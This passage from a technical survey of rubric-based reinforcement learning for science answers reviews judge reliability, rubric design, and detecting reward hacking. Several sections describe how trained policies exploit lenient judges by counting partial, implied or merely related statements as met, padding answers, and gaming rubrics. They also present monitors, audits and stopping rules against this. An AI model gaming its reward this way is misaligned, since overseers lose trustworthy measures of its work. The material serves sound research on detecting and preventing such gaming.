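Outside evidence can correct a mistake that the whole group shares. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the team targeted particular problems, but not when it chose them at random. In another, using a tool that checked the answers to adjust the weight of each vote improved the result, even though only 25 to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right. Using the tool to discard votes made the result worse. A similar tool could check a physics calculation, but an expert would have to check most explanations in biology.

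### Agreement between free-text answers

Voting works only if a program can match equivalent answers. Eight explanations of why ice expands will be worded eight different ways, so each gets one vote. A model judge could group answers by meaning, but it would have to determine, for example, whether a definition of a leiomyoma that lists common locations matches one that doesn't. The Dr. SCI judge failed at this kind of comparison.

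In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) merge the answers instead of counting them. A frozen copy of the original policy is given eight rollouts, but not the question, and tries to reconcile them in a single answer. The same copy then turns the merged answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o checks each rollout against the criteria, and the rollout's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

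They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the health conversations in HealthBench and report relative gains of up to 30%. The models' own criteria worked about as well as physicians' criteria for two of the three models. Using these criteria also worked better than asking the judge directly whether a rollout matched the merged answer. GPT-4o also graded the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o scores highly.

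Their mathematics results suggest how often merging corrects a shared mistake. For Qwen3-4B, the merged answer differed from the majority on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86% of those cases, or about 4% of all questions. The majority was wrong on about 19%, so merging corrected only about a fifth of the majority's mistakes. In free text, an uncorrected mistake can become a criterion that every rollout has to meet. The gains also level off once the rollouts become similar, because there are few differences left to reconcile.

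These experiments covered health advice and mathematics. A free-text science question may have a more definite answer than a health conversation, so a merged answer that is fluent but wrong could do more harm for the science question.

### A judge that sees only the question and the response

A judge without a reference often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the response. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models that each answered questions and judged answers. The test had 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, some from GPQA Diamond. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't show them to the judges.

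The judges caught fewer mistakes when the answering model was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the drop is unlikely to be due to harder problems.

The false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution, J would be only 0.17 for the stronger model.

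Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious errors. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, which gives the judge fewer signs that the answer is wrong. The pattern also held for the knowledge and reasoning questions, and for nearly all the judges.

The judges also rejected many right answers on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of the questions and 0.6% in the easiest. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard questions, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. A more capable judge made little difference on the hardest questions, where a missing answer key is most difficult to replace.

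The study compared saved answers from different models and didn't train a policy on the verdicts. A judge could plausibly also miss more mistakes as a single policy improves, but Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. If it happens, a team that tests its judge only before training will overestimate how well the judge works later.

### Rubrics written without reference answers

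Writing the criteria before the judge sees a response seems to help even without a reference answer. In the HealthBench experiment from the last section, rubrics written without references led to a score of 32.0%, compared with 23.9% for a judge with no rubric or reference and 35.9% for rubrics written from references. One likely reason is that with a rubric, the judge applies the same standard to every rollout, so a persuasive response has less influence on what the judge looks for.

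*Rubrics as Rewards* also compared the models that wrote the rubrics:

| Rubric writer | Reference answer available | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | No | 31.1% |

The references raised o3-mini's result by 3.5 points. GPT-4o came within two points of the best score without them, close to the 34.8% achieved with physicians' rubrics. The size of the model writing the rubrics mattered surprisingly little, since the smallest Qwen model did slightly better than one more than four times as large.

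Lacking a reference would probably do more harm in science than in health. A model can write a useful health criterion, such as advising the user to see a doctor, without having the diagnosis, but its criterion about the main gas in exhaled air won't be useful if it mistakes that gas for carbon dioxide. The comparison also assumes good references, and a rubric based on a wrong reference could easily be worse than a rubric written without one.

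### Criteria from retrieved documents

A model that writes rubrics can look up missing facts. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers, then write a long answer with citations. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples from GPT-5. For reinforcement learning, they used about 9,000 questions and revised the rubric criteria as the policy changed.

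1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the documents it finds. These criteria stay in use throughout training. (About 4,000 questions came from *Rubrics as Rewards* and kept their existing rubrics.)
2. During training, the policy writes a group of rollouts, making its own searches along the way.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the rollouts with their search results, and the current criteria. It adds positive criteria for strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to get a better citation score.
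4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each rollout 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The weighted total, together with smaller rewards for format, searching and citations, goes into a variant of GRPO.
5. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the rollouts score the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

The last step keeps the rubric short, but it can delete a correct criterion when all the rollouts share a mistake. If every rollout's answer is "carbon dioxide", a new criterion requiring "nitrogen" scores them all the same, so the step deletes it. A later rollout with the right answer may then get no credit for it, unless the initial rubric already included the point. New criteria can also be wrong, because GPT-4.1 writes them partly from whatever pages the policy found.

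Two of the tests concern science. SQAv2 requires syntheses of scientific literature and also scores citations, and ResearchQA contains research questions from many fields.

| Model | SQAv2 | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 46.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 75.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 79.2 |

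Reinforcement learning added 16.0 points on SQAv2 and 7.2 on ResearchQA. These are large gains for such a small model, and it beat OpenAI's much more expensive system on one of the two tests. (OpenAI's ResearchQA score comes from a sample of 100 questions.)

It is much less clear that the retrieved documents made the difference. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric in shorter runs of 500 steps, starting from an earlier fine-tuned model:

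| Rubric | SQAv2 | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 68.6 |
| The same general criteria for every question | 80.6 | 65.0 |
| Written for each question, without a search | 83.2 | 66.6 |
| Written for each question, from a search | 82.8 | 66.9 |

On the science tests, rubrics written with and without a search perform almost equally well. The paper concludes that search-based rubrics work best, but their lead in the overall average comes from HealthBench and a general research test. All three kinds of rubric lowered the ResearchQA score in these runs, which were short and took their questions from a single source.

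The evidence for revising the criteria is also indirect. Leaving out the revisions lowered the average score across three tests by up to 2 points, but only one of those tests, SQAv2, is about science. A strong rubric writer doesn't seem essential. After 1,000 steps, a version in which Qwen3-8B both wrote and judged the criteria scored 85.3 on SQAv2 and 69.2 on ResearchQA, compared with 85.8 and 70.2 with GPT models in those roles.

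DR Tulu also tested a citation reward for claims supported by their cited sources. It continued one run with and without this reward, and the two versions performed about equally well, so the rubric seems to account for most of the improvement.

A citation check only shows that a source supports a claim. The source may be wrong, or the response may leave out what the question asked for. The team also tested DR Tulu on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants. It was competitive with search systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini in how often its sources fully supported its claims, but its answers included fewer of the facts the experts wanted.

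## Detecting a model that games its reward

A rising training reward can mean that the answers are improving or that the policy is learning to exploit its judge's mistakes. The reward alone doesn't show which is happening, because the same judge produces it. Detecting the problem requires a second measurement that isn't used in training.

### Two judges and a reference panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) got this second measurement from a reference panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that re-graded the policy's responses but never influenced its training. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses as the training judge, so any difference in reward comes from the judging. It counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed that it was.

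The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using rubrics from RubricHub, on 19,806 science questions and, separately, on 12,519 medical questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong and much more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise had the same setup.

Before training, they compared several possible judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 science questions. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

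| Judge | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | J if 50% of criteria are met | J if 30% are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% | 0.35 | 0.51 |

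The paper calls its two error figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but in each row they and the agreement add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all criteria. A false-positive rate is a share of the unmet criteria only. If half the criteria are met, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate is 19.8 / 50 = 0.396 and its false-negative rate is 4.4 / 50 = 0.088, so J, the signal that remains after random errors, is about 0.52. Half is probably too high, since the untrained policy's panel reward on science test questions was 0.30. If 30% are met, the rates are 0.28 and 0.15, and J is 0.57.

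That would be tolerable if the errors were random, but all five judges wrongly accept more answers than they wrongly reject, and a policy can exploit wrong acceptances. The last row is a reason for concern about Dr. SCI, whose judge, Qwen3-4B, is a much smaller model from the same family.

### Counting the new credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that every panel member rejects:

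exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel / weight of all new credits

Here is an invented rubric for the question of why ice floats:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge at step 100 | Judge at step 125 | Panel votes in favor at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that water expands when it freezes | 1 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Names hydrogen bonds as the cause | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
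| Describes the open lattice that the bonds form | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Compares the densities of ice and water | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Says that water is densest near 4 °C | 1 | Met | Met | 0 |

Three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 7. The panel unanimously rejects only the lattice criterion, so the rate is 3/7, or 43%. The judge is also wrong about the 4 °C criterion, but it had already made that mistake before, so it doesn't count. One panel member accepts the density comparison, so that doesn't count as a mistake either. A majority rule would raise the rate to 4/7, or 57%, which is why the paper describes its figures as lower bounds.

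With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 63% to 75% in science and from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 19% and 28% in science and between 15% and 21% in medicine, with no upward trend. When the team repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

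Any imperfect judge gives some wrong credit, so a wrong-credit rate above zero doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. If the untrained policy meets 30% of its science criteria, the error table implies that about 44% of the credit GPT-4o-mini gives is wrong, compared with 17% for GPT-OSS-120B. By that estimate, the rate for GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, was only a little above its ordinary level of error during training, while the rate for GPT-4o-mini started well above its own and kept climbing. Part of that climb could have happened without exploitation, because once a policy has credit for the easy criteria, new credit has to come from harder ones, on which a weak judge may be wrong more often.

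The rate is more convincing alongside the panel's reward. When the science policy was trained with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.36 by step 250 and then hovered between 0.34 and 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. The policy learned something from the weak judge, but gained nothing from training after step 250. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and fell back to 27.7% by step 450. It lost 19% of its gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. The medical policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

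The panel's grades can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with experts who graded responses to 100 science and 100 medical questions. On macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on passes and fails and has a maximum of 100, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.1 in science, so by this test the panel grades no better than the strong training judge. GPT-4o-mini scored 74.5. The responses also came from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

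### Three kinds of judging mistake

The team collected 53,447 criteria that a training judge had credited but the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 described each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The science examples here are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Example of a criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | Says that ice is less dense than water and explains why | A response that only gives the densities |
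| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | States that the shorter-lived quantum state has the wider energy spread | A correct calculation that never draws this conclusion |
| Something related counts as the exact point | 29.4% | Says that a leiomyoma consists of smooth muscle | A response that says "muscle tissue" |

A generous grader makes these mistakes, and they are much harder to notice than the placeholder that Dr. SCI's first judge accepted. A policy can exploit them by mentioning many topics without saying anything precise about any of them. According to *MetaRubric* (2026), if a vague statement earns the same credit as the required fact during GRPO, the criterion no longer separates the two responses, and the vague response can get the larger advantage by picking up a point on another criterion.

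A stricter prompt may not be enough. The judges already had instructions to accept a criterion only if every part was met, yet their most common mistake was accepting criteria that were only partly met. Splitting compound criteria looks more promising because it removes the opportunity for that mistake. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. That may reflect a weakness common to language-model judges, or the habits of the models that sorted the mistakes into types.

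### A check that needs no judge

A panel costs money, and some teams can't use one, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy usually behaves with how it behaves when given the rubric.

1. The rubric goes into the policy's prompt, and the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 questions.
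2. The policy computes the average log-probability per token of each response, with the rubric still in the prompt.
3. It does the same for the identical text with the rubric removed.
4. The gap is the figure without the rubric minus the figure with it, averaged over all the responses.

If a response averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. The calculation doesn't use a judge, so persuading a judge doesn't directly improve the gap.

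Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training judge's reward always peaked at or near the end, so it didn't show when to stop training.

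The gap could also close because the responses written with the rubric got worse. The team checked this in the two runs with weak judges. In science, the panel's reward for those responses stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 throughout. Longer responses don't explain the result either. They grew to 2.4 times their original length with the weak science judge and 1.6 times with the strong one, but the gap stopped closing in the weak-judge run.

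However, calculating the gap means treating the rubric as correct about what a good answer is. A policy that learned to repeat the confusion in the archosaur rubric would bring the gap closer to zero. A team can therefore use the gap to help decide when to stop, but not to judge whether the rubric is any good.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also game a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original policy with the one trained by the strong medical judge, on 500 questions. Panel members who saw the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

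| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Overall quality fell less in science than in medicine. The drop was 1.65 points versus 2.26 with the weak judge, and 0.31 versus 0.95 with the strong one. Science with the strong judge was the best case, but even there the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

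The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

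Longer responses also contained more false claims. But the proportion of false claims was hardly different in responses that met more of the presence criteria, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. This evidence is correlational, since the team didn't train on a rubric with a different balance.

The comparison without a rubric is also biased. Its prompt told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable but favors the original policy's short answers. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. No human compared the two policies' responses, so it is safer to conclude that the rubric missed something important than that the trained policy was worse by a full point.

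Several proposals try to add the missing penalties to the rubric. One of the comparison methods in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds two criteria to every rubric: each part of the response must be necessary, and each claim must be correct. The second is hard for a cheap judge to apply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria so that the response has to meet all of them, and gives each group a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the response contains. An ordinary deduction is weaker because a policy can earn the points back by adding material. A response can still make up for one failed group by doing well on another.

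### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. At each step, they remove a new random 30% to 50% of the criteria from each rubric before computing the reward. They remove the same criteria for all rollouts of a question, so GRPO can still compare the rollouts. The judge grades the full rubric as before, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

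On average, dropout shrinks the differences between rollouts, but GRPO cancels this out by dividing by the standard deviation. The remaining effect is noise, which mostly affects responses that lead because of a single criterion. Suppose one rollout leads by 4 points because of one criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by 4 points because of four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

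The experiments trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on ResearchQA. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Best score, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
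| 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved every late score, by up to 7 points, but stopping training in time helped far more. The largest model peaked near step 200, and its best score without dropout was 10 points above its late average with dropout. Dropout reduces the harm from stopping too late, but a team still needs to stop in time.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. One science rubric in the paper has 16 criteria for a question about rolling a die, and several restate the same step. If three criteria are nearly identical and each is independently dropped with a 50% chance, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which added another 1.5 to 2.2 points in science.

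Nearly all of these results come from single runs, except for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which was trained twice with each kind of dropout. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, and block dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9. The paper reports a 2.8-point advantage for block dropout from the later pair of runs, but in the earlier pair block dropout scored 1.1 points lower. Gains of two or three points are therefore uncertain, though the 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

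### Giving the judge less to do

Some criteria in a rubric have exact answers even when the question as a whole doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check these criteria. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the target, and the program then compares that value with the target. A model that can see the target may copy it instead of reading the response, much as Dr. SCI's judge did with the placeholder. A judge still grades the remaining criteria.

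The grader was tested on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, the latter split evenly among four types. The last four columns give the share of bad responses that wrongly earned credit.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
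| Target visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The version without the program was slightly more accurate on ordinary responses but worse on every kind of bad response. A team that chose its judge only by accuracy on ordinary responses would have picked the version that was easier to exploit. The full method still gave undeserved credit to 18% of the responses written to fool it. These tasks all involve images and mostly have short answers, and free-text biology questions will have fewer criteria that a program can check.

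### Searching the training logs

A panel can only apply the criteria it has, so someone also has to read the responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could do some of this reading. To know when hacking began, they induced it by training Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health tasks with a bonus added to the reward whenever a response had one chosen superficial feature. They dated the onset to the step at which the bonus clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

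Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It tended to start earlier when the feature already correlated with good answers. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern for rewarded phrases in arithmetic.

The agent saw the logged questions, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, proposed a shortcut, measured how common it was and narrowed down the step where it took hold. In five of the six runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference. In the sixth, where the feature spread gradually, it was 82 steps late but still within the range of plausible onsets. Two simpler monitors, which read each step in isolation, missed three of the six runs, because a change of style is hard to see without an earlier response for comparison. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure the agent's false alarm rate.

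Audits can also change the rewards used in training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its models, describes regular audits during large runs on agent tasks. When a grader confirmed that a rollout had cheated, that rollout's reward became zero before the trainer computed the group's advantages. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout, though this figure excludes cheating that the audits missed.

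### A monitoring routine and a stopping rule

Together, these studies suggest a routine that costs little next to the training itself.

1. Before training, set aside 300 questions. Have the panel and some experts grade the untrained policy's responses, and calculate the training judge's error rates. To the blank and truncated answers suggested earlier for testing the judge, add irrelevant ones and plausible but wrong ones.
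2. During training, save a sample of full responses with the verdict on each criterion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, also recommends recording the version of the reward code, so that a team can re-score old responses after changing it.
3. Every 25 steps, have the policy answer the 300 questions. Record the training judge's reward, the panel's reward, the exploitation rate, the self-internalization gap and the average length.
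4. Every 100 steps, have the panel compare the policy with its starting version without the rubric, showing each pair in both orders. An expert should read the highest-scoring responses and a sample of the credits that the panel rejected.

Each check in the third step takes 900 calls, with three panel members each making one call per response. At Dr. SCI's scale, the policy produces about 205,000 rollouts between checks. The panel's verdicts can't be part of the reward, because a policy trained on them could learn to exploit them too.

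The stopping rule should use the panel's reward rather than the training judge's scores or the optimizer's metrics. *EvalStop* (2026) compared stopping rules for models trained on human feedback. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught 38.3% of the runs with hacking and ended 24.7% of the healthy runs. A rule based on a separate evaluation ended only 1.5% of the healthy runs.

A simple version is to stop training when the panel's reward has not beaten its previous best for 100 steps, and keep the best checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench scores, recorded every 50 steps, allow a rough test. With the weak judge, the rule stops training at step 300 and keeps the policy from step 200, which has the highest score of that run. With the strong judge, training continues to step 450 and the rule keeps the policy from step 350, again the best of its run. Two runs are a small test,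 and noise in the scores can move the apparent peak by a checkpoint or two.

This rule can't detect a fault in the rubric, so the comparison without the rubric needs its own limit. If the panel prefers the starting policy on clearly more than half of the questions, the team should pause training even if every rubric score is rising. An expert then has to decide whether the new responses are worse or only longer than the panel likes. If they are worse, the team should repair the rubric and resume from the last checkpoint that passed the comparison, because a policy that has learned to pad its answers may take a long time to unlearn it.

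## Measuring whether the answers improved

The checks in the last section help a team decide when to stop training. The team still has to find out whether the trained model answers science questions better than the original model, and how much of any improvement came from the reward.

### What each test measures

GPQA Diamond tests whether a model can pick the right answer from four options on 198 hard questions. GPQA-General, which Chen and colleagues built with GPT-4o in four steps, has the same questions without the options.

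1. GPT-4o decides whether a question has one right answer or whether any answer that meets some criterion would be right, as in the energy-level question.
2. If there is one right answer, the correct option becomes the reference answer. Otherwise, GPT-4o extracts the criterion from the worked explanation.
3. GPT-4o checks that the correct option meets the extracted criterion.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it makes sense without options.

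The third step can catch a criterion that is too strict, but not one that is too loose. For the energy-level question, "greater than 10⁻¹² eV" would pass this step, although all three wrong options meet it too. Checking that the wrong options fail would easily catch such a criterion, but Chen and colleagues don't describe this check or a review by scientists.

ResearchQA and SQAv2 (a version of ScholarQA) require long answers, which a judge grades against a list of criteria. Huang and colleagues tested RSRL on 487 ResearchQA questions and 100 SQAv2 questions. Their models answered SQAv2 from memory, and their score averages the share of expected points covered and the answer's precision. DR Tulu's models could search, and their scores included citations, so DR Tulu's 88.3 on SQAv2 isn't comparable with RSRL's 85.8.

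Scientists had a much larger role in OpenAI's *FrontierScience* test (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its public version has two parts. Former olympiad medalists and national team coaches wrote the 100 Olympiad questions, which have short answers. Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote the 60 Research questions, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours, and at least two other experts reviewed each one. Every Research question has a 10-point rubric that covers intermediate steps as well as the conclusion, and an answer needs 7 points to pass.

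Experts wrote the rubrics, but GPT-5 grades the answers. Wang and colleagues report that its judgments did not differ meaningfully from human ones when it used the rubric. GPT-5 is also one of the models they tested, so it graded its own answers. Wang and colleagues discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models did well on, which probably puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. This filtering can also raise the share of faulty questions, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

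Newer tests move toward whole research tasks. *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026) gives models expert-written tasks in an environment where they can run code. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reconstructs complete physics projects, and some of its rubrics check for reward hacking and invented results.

### Small models and the frontier

When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and the expert baseline was 70%. Two years later, according to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. OpenAI has since released newer models, but they have little room left to improve on this test.

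Dr. SCI's best model has 4 billion parameters and scores 63.2%. That is good for its size and slightly above OpenAI's older o1-mini, at 60.0%, but below the expert baseline and far below frontier models. An improvement in a model this small shows that a training method can work, but not that it would improve a frontier model.

FrontierScience leaves more room for improvement. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research questions, where GPT-5 also scored 25%. But the Research set has only 60 questions, so the 95% Wilson interval for a 25% score runs from 16% to 37%.

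Nobody has published an expert baseline for GPQA-General, so its practical maximum is unknown. Dr. SCI's model scores 32.4% on it, about half its multiple-choice score of 63.2%. Guessing explains part of the difference. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its multiple-choice score is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives a k of 51% for this model. The remaining gap of 19 points between 51% and 32.4% could come from clues in the options, poor reference answers, or right answers that the judge rejects.

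### Where Dr. SCI's gain came from

Chen and colleagues trained two models from the same base. The thinking model reasons at length before it answers, and the instruct model answers more directly. In the table, both kinds of reinforcement learning start from the fine-tuned model in the second row.

| Stage | GPQA Diamond, thinking | GPQA-General, thinking | GPQA Diamond, instruct | GPQA-General, instruct |
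|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.7 | 5.6 | 36.7 | 5.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.2 | 26.3 | 50.6 | 17.8 |
| Then 100,000 verifiable questions | 62.5 | 32.8 | 54.5 | 22.7 |
| Or the full reinforcement learning recipe | 63.2 | 32.4 | 56.6 | 24.3 |

Most of the gain came before any reward was used. For the thinking model, fine-tuning on a million responses from stronger models accounts for 22.5 of the 26.5 points gained on GPQA Diamond (85%) and 20.7 of the 26.8 gained on GPQA-General (77%). For the instruct model, the shares are 70% and 65%. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, because GPQA-General grades only the boxed final answer, and a base model that omits the box gets no credit even if its answer is correct.

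Fine-tuning also seems to have made reinforcement learning more useful on free text. When Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it added 1.8 points on GPQA-General. When they first fine-tuned the model on a million responses, reinforcement learning with verifiable questions added 6.5 points.

The last two rows cast doubt on how much the rubric reward adds. The third row used only verifiable questions and a rule checker. The full recipe added open-ended questions, rubrics and the longer curriculum, yet the thinking model did no better on free text (32.4 against 32.8). The instruct model gained 1.6 points. Rubrics looked more valuable in the earlier comparison of rewards, but that comparison started from a model fine-tuned on only 50,000 responses. Perhaps the thinking model had already learned from a million responses most of what the rubrics could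 teach it. The runs differ in several ways, so they can't show whether this is the reason. But a team that has a good set of responses to imitate should try the cheaper rule checker before generating half a million rubrics.

### How big a difference has to be

A test is a sample of the questions someone could ask, so another 198 questions of the same kind would give a different score. For a model that scores 50%, the formula used earlier for audits gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 198) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 7 points either way.

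Chen and colleagues average ten attempts per question, which removes only part of this uncertainty. Suppose a model always solves 30% of the questions, never solves another 30%, and solves each of the other 40% half the time. The standard error is 3.6 points with one attempt per question and 2.8 with ten. Even with infinitely many attempts, it would be 2.75, because a different set of questions could have been easier or harder. Repeated attempts also don't measure how much the score would change if the team retrained the model with a different random seed.

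Supervised fine-tuning raised the thinking model's score by 22.5 points. That is much more than sampling error would likely produce, because the difference between two independent scores in this range has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The 4.0-point gain from reinforcement learning is within one standard error. Larger tests give better evidence that reinforcement learning helped. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, the thinking model's score rose from 67.8 to 75.6, far more than sampling error can explain.

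Differences between reward schemes are usually smaller. On GPQA Diamond, the Dr. SCI reward beat the plain rubric average by 2.1 points, or about four questions. Comparing the two models question by question can help, because questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out. Suppose each model answers every question once and the first leads by four:

| Only the first model is right | Only the second model is right | Lead | 95% interval for the lead |
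|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 48 | 2.0 points | −7.9 to +11.9 |
| 22 | 18 | 2.0 points | −4.2 to +8.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.0 points | −1.4 to +5.4 |

Two unrelated models would produce about the same result as the first row, so pairing doesn't help there. The interval shrinks as the models become more alike, but it includes zero in every row. Even four wins and no losses wouldn't be convincing, since four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. With one attempt per question, a model has to lead by at least six questions, or 3 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

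Several attempts per question make the paired comparison more precise. The team subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each question, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √198 to get the standard error of the average difference. A two-point lead is statistically significant only if the standard deviation is below about 14 points. If it is 25 points, the team needs about 1,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference. Chen and colleagues report only totals, so others can't do this calculation for the Dr. SCI reward.

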